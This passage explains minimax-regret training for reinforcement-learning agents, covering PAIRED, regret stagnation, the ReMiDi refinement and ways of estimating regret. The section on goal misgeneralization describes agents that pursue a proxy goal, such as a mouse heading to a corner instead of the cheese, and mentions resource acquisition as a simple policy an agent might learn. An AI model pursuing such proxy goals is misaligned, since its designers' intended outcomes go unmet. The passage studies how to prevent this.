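All three methods produced agents that could handle simpler layouts, so PAIRED's advantage appeared mainly when the route was long and winding. Even on those routes, its agents failed more than half the time.

A regret-maximizing adversary can also fail to learn. In one version of PAIRED, the adversary chose what to put in each square of the grid, one at a time. Agents trained this way could solve only mazes whose shortest route averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version in the main experiments. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained adversary built mostly impossible mazes, so both agents scored zero and the adversary had no gap between their scores to learn from. The gap can also be zero on a solvable level if neither agent has learned to solve it yet.

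### When success has a clear meaning

Dennis and colleagues also prove a theorem about when minimax regret produces an agent that succeeds wherever it can. It has three conditions:

- Every possible score counts as either a success, between *S*min and *S*max, or a failure, between *F*min and *F*max.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure, *S*min − *F*max, is larger than the range of scores within either class.
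- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Under these conditions, every minimax-regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. The policy in the third condition succeeds on all of those levels, so its regret there is at most *S*max − *S*min. On any other level its regret is at most *F*max − *F*min. Both bounds are smaller than the gap. A policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it can't have the smallest maximum regret.

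Maximin has no such guarantee. Suppose that scores from 75 to 100 are successes and scores from −1 to 0 are failures. Policy A scores 0 on both of two levels. Policy B scores 100 on the first level and −1 on the second, where success is impossible. Maximin selects A and gives up 100 to avoid losing 1, which is the mistake the farmer made over the lost seed. Minimax regret selects B, because B's largest regret is 1 and A's is 100.

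Random training doesn't guarantee a policy that avoids failure either. Suppose there are five levels, and one policy scores 75 on all of them. Five other policies each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, and each fails on a different level. Laplace's rule selects one of these five because they average 80, while the steady policy averages 75. Minimax regret selects the steady policy because its largest regret is 25, while each of the others has a largest regret of 100.

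Whether this counts against Laplace's rule depends on what the scores mean. If they measure everything the designers care about, and the levels are equally likely, an average of 80 is better than 75. The theorem is useful to designers who care much more about whether the agent succeeds than about how well. Rawls made a similar assumption when he defended maximin for people who care little about anything above an acceptable minimum.

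The patient's case fails the third condition because each drug is unsafe for carriers of one kind of variant. If she could see which variant she had, the single policy of taking E for the rare variant and D otherwise would work in every state. The theorem therefore applies most naturally to agents that can tell which situation they are in.

### Mazes that look the same

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied what happens when an agent can't tell its situations apart. In their main example, some levels are T-mazes, where the agent must turn left or right at a junction. The goal is at one end, but the agent can't see which. Reaching it earns 1 and turning the wrong way earns −1, so the agent faces the same kind of problem as the patient.

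In a T-maze, the agent doesn't know where the goal is, so it can do no better than turn at random, for an average reward of 0. An agent that knew would earn 1, so the regret is 1.0, and training can't reduce it. The other levels are ordinary mazes that pay 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so even an agent that never finds the goal has a regret of at most 0.9. A regret-maximizing adversary therefore ends up choosing only T-mazes, half with the goal on the left and half with it on the right. The agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze, even though it could have done so without doing worse in the T-mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

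This can happen even when training works as intended, because the largest regret is 1.0 whether the agent solves every ordinary maze or none of them. Minimax regret therefore ranks a competent agent equal to an incompetent one. Maximin ranked planting equal to leaving the field bare for much the same reason.

Raising the reward for solving ordinary mazes would only partly help. If the reward were 2, the agent's regret in those mazes could be as high as 2, and the adversary would use them until that regret fell to 1. The agent would then solve each one about half the time, with no pressure to improve.

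The remedy that Beukman and colleagues propose is to apply minimax regret repeatedly:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and the levels that the adversary uses against it.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise when it follows this policy on those levels. A situation here includes everything the agent has seen and done so far.
3. Set those levels aside and minimize the largest regret on the rest, changing the agent's behaviour only in other situations.
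4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

In the example, the first round fixes the agent's behavior in T-mazes, and in the second the agent learns to solve ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round preserves the overall limit on regret, leaves regret unchanged on the levels already set aside, and never increases the largest regret on the remaining ones.

Their algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), approximates this procedure. It keeps a store of high-regret levels and trains the agent on them for a fixed number of rounds. It then starts a new store, leaving out any level the agent couldn't distinguish from one in an earlier store.

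One test was a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. In about half the levels, the agent could see which lever was correct, and it gained 1 point for choosing it or lost 1 for choosing another. In the other half, the answer was hidden and the agent gained or lost 10 points. Guessing leaves a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while regret can't exceed 2 when the answer is visible. Ordinary regret-based training therefore concentrated on the levels with hidden answers, and the agent kept choosing almost at random even when it could see the correct lever. The agent trained with ReMiDi also guessed when the answer was hidden, but it always chose correctly when the answer was visible.

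Another test used four simulated robots. Some levels required them to walk, and others required an action that they had no way of knowing, with a very large reward or penalty. These are their average scores for walking after training:

| Robot | Regret-based training | Reward-minimizing adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
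| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that no agent could remove. They report that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy can often do well on all the levels. Researchers also usually have only rough estimates of regret, so the adversary settles less firmly on the worst levels. Stagnation could become more common as the estimates improve and the simulated worlds become more complex.

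### How the refinement differs from leximin

Like leximin, the refinement leaves the worst cases as they are and improves the next-worst. But leximin requires exact ties, so losing a few seeds made it useless to the farmer. In the mazes, ties under minimax regret are less easily broken by small changes in reward. If the reward for an ordinary maze were 0.91 instead of 0.9, the largest regret would still be 1.0 for every agent that turns at random in the T-mazes, and the refinement would still select among those agents.

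Leximin also gives a catastrophe more weight when someone describes it as two states instead of one. ReMiDi avoids this by excluding copies of earlier levels from its later stores, since a copy looks the same to the agent as the original.

The refinement can't help when the agent can't tell the levels apart. Suppose, in the drug example, that E's side effects make patients with neither variant worse off by 10, and that the patient can't toss a coin. Both drugs then have a largest regret of 150. Applying leximin to the regrets would favour D, because its second-largest regret is 0, compared with 10 for E. But if the first round of the refinement had chosen E, later rounds couldn't change that choice, because a patient who doesn't know her variant has the same information whichever variant she has, if any. Beukman and colleagues leave a full leximin version of minimax regret to future work.

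Another example shows why they fix the agent's earlier behaviour instead of minimizing regret anew in each situation. An agent is in one of two worlds and sees a signal that is right 99% of the time in either. It must then bet $100 on which world it is in. Following the signal gains $98 on average in both worlds, for a regret of 2. But if the agent considers only the bet itself after seeing the signal, it can win or lose $100 in either world, so minimax regret recommends tossing a coin. As a plan made in advance, this has a regret of 100. It ignores the signal, because it treats the two worlds as if the agent had learned nothing about them. Halpern and Leung's student abandoned her exam plan because of a similar change in the comparison.

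### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply minimax regret to a safety problem called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns to pursue a proxy goal that usually required the same behaviour as the intended goal during training. For instance, if the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner of the maze during training, the mouse may learn to go to that corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still navigates the maze skilfully, but to the wrong place.

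A distinguishing level is one where pursuing the proxy can mean doing badly at the true goal. Let α be the share of such levels in training and β their share among the levels the agent meets in use. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, some policy meets this condition while pursuing the proxy on every level. The policy loses points only on distinguishing levels, and at most 1 on each, so its training average is at most α below the best. If pursuing the proxy lowers the score by more than *C* on each distinguishing level, the policy's average in use is more than β*C* below the best.

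For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels and ε is 0.02. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so it passes. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the levels it meets later, and the mouse loses more than 0.5 each time it misses the cheese, its average loss is more than 0.45. The theorem shows that training could accept such a mouse, but not that it would produce one.

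Their second theorem concerns an agent whose maximum regret is within ε of the smallest achievable. If the agent can see the whole level, its average score is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels. A single policy can then be optimal on every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A mouse that ignores the cheese has a large regret on some level, and the adversary can keep choosing that level however rare it would otherwise be.

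Minimax regret ignores how likely each case is, which made it useless to the patient but is an advantage here. The mouse can learn to find the cheese in unusual places without getting any worse at finding it in the corner, whereas the patient can protect herself against one variant only by exposing herself to the other.

The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters. Including a set of T-mazes would allow the mouse a regret of up to 1.0 on all the other levels, including those where it ignores the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like Beukman's could deal with this. The theorem also assumes that training gets close to the smallest maximum regret. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues that learning can favour a simpler policy over one with lower regret, and that goal misgeneralization is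 arguably an example. For instance, acquiring resources in every environment might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. They compared random training with two methods that look for high-regret levels. Prioritized level replay stores these levels and reuses them, and ACCEL also makes small changes to them. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that random training needed to avoid learning the proxy.

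| Game | True goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact regrets worked well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. In the dish game, 1,500 million steps of random training did less to prevent the problem than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

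These shares depend on details of the games. In the dish game, the agent's input showed the dish in six layers and the cheese in one, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the dish also had a single layer, even random training produced agents that were fairly resistant to the proxy.

An adversary also can't use levels it can't produce. When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes could move the cheese or alter the numbers of keys and chests. The reward must also be correct on the rare levels. In the lava experiment, an adversary that filled the training maps with lava would not have taught the robot to avoid it, because the designer's reward left lava out.

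### Estimating regret

ACCEL's best results relied on exact regrets, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtained by calculating the shortest routes through each maze. They also tried estimating regret without this calculation, as the agent's highest score so far on a level minus its current average. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random training in the keys game.

Ordinary levels in that game had 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent that hoards keys wastes time on the distinguishing levels. But because chests are scarce there, the agent rarely gets a high score by chance, so the regret estimate has no high score to compare with its current performance. The estimated regret is therefore small, and the adversary chooses other levels. ACCEL seems to have suffered more than simple replay because it also stored variations of the wrong levels.

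Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, find a similar bias in two widely used estimates of regret, which both tend to favour levels that the agent already solves. One averages the amounts by which the agent does better than it predicted, but on a hard level it is more likely to do worse. The other compares the agent's score with its best so far, which is informative only if the agent has succeeded at least once.

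Their alternative uses the agent's predictions during an attempt. Suppose the agent expects to score 0.2 at the start of a maze, finds a key and then expects 0.7. If the predictions are accurate and nothing in the maze is random, the best policy can score at least 0.7, because it could go straight to the key. The agent's regret is therefore at least 0.5, ignoring any discount for delay. Predictions can be too optimistic, though, which would make an impossible level seem to have high regret. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved. This excludes impossible levels, but also possible ones that are still too hard for the agent.

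They tested the estimate in mazes where the agent sometimes had to fetch a key to unlock a door, and it improved both prioritized level replay and ACCEL. They also introduced a generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it, so it can learn which parts caused trouble. The generator did better than the other methods when the training mazes grew from 13 squares across to 17 and 21, but training took about four times as long.

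Some researchers have stopped estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, which favours those that the agent solves only some of the time. The usual formula is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. Levels that are impossible or already mastered score zero. But the score is highest when *p* is one half, the success rate of an agent that turns at random in a T-maze, so selecting by learnability could also fill the training with T-mazes. Learnability also did poorly in the mazes with keys, where Mead and colleagues suggest that looking only at the final result of each attempt misses too much.

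Most of this evidence comes from small mazes and simulated robots. Beukman and colleagues cite a 2023 project in a much more varied simulated world as part of the evidence that training on high-regret levels helps agents in unfamiliar ones. But Mead and colleagues describe the usual test environments as toys. Their generator depends on identifying which features of a level the agent can currently see, which is harder in a 3D game or for a real robot. They suggest using a learned model of the world to generate what the agent sees. *COvolve* (2026) describes another way to make training more varied, in which language models write both the environments and the agents' policies in a zero-sum game.

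Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding the rare levels where an agent goes wrong. The keys game is a reason for caution, because the more flexible adversary did worse there than simple replay when both used the same poor estimate. In more complex environments, designers will seldom be able to check the estimates by calculating the shortest route.
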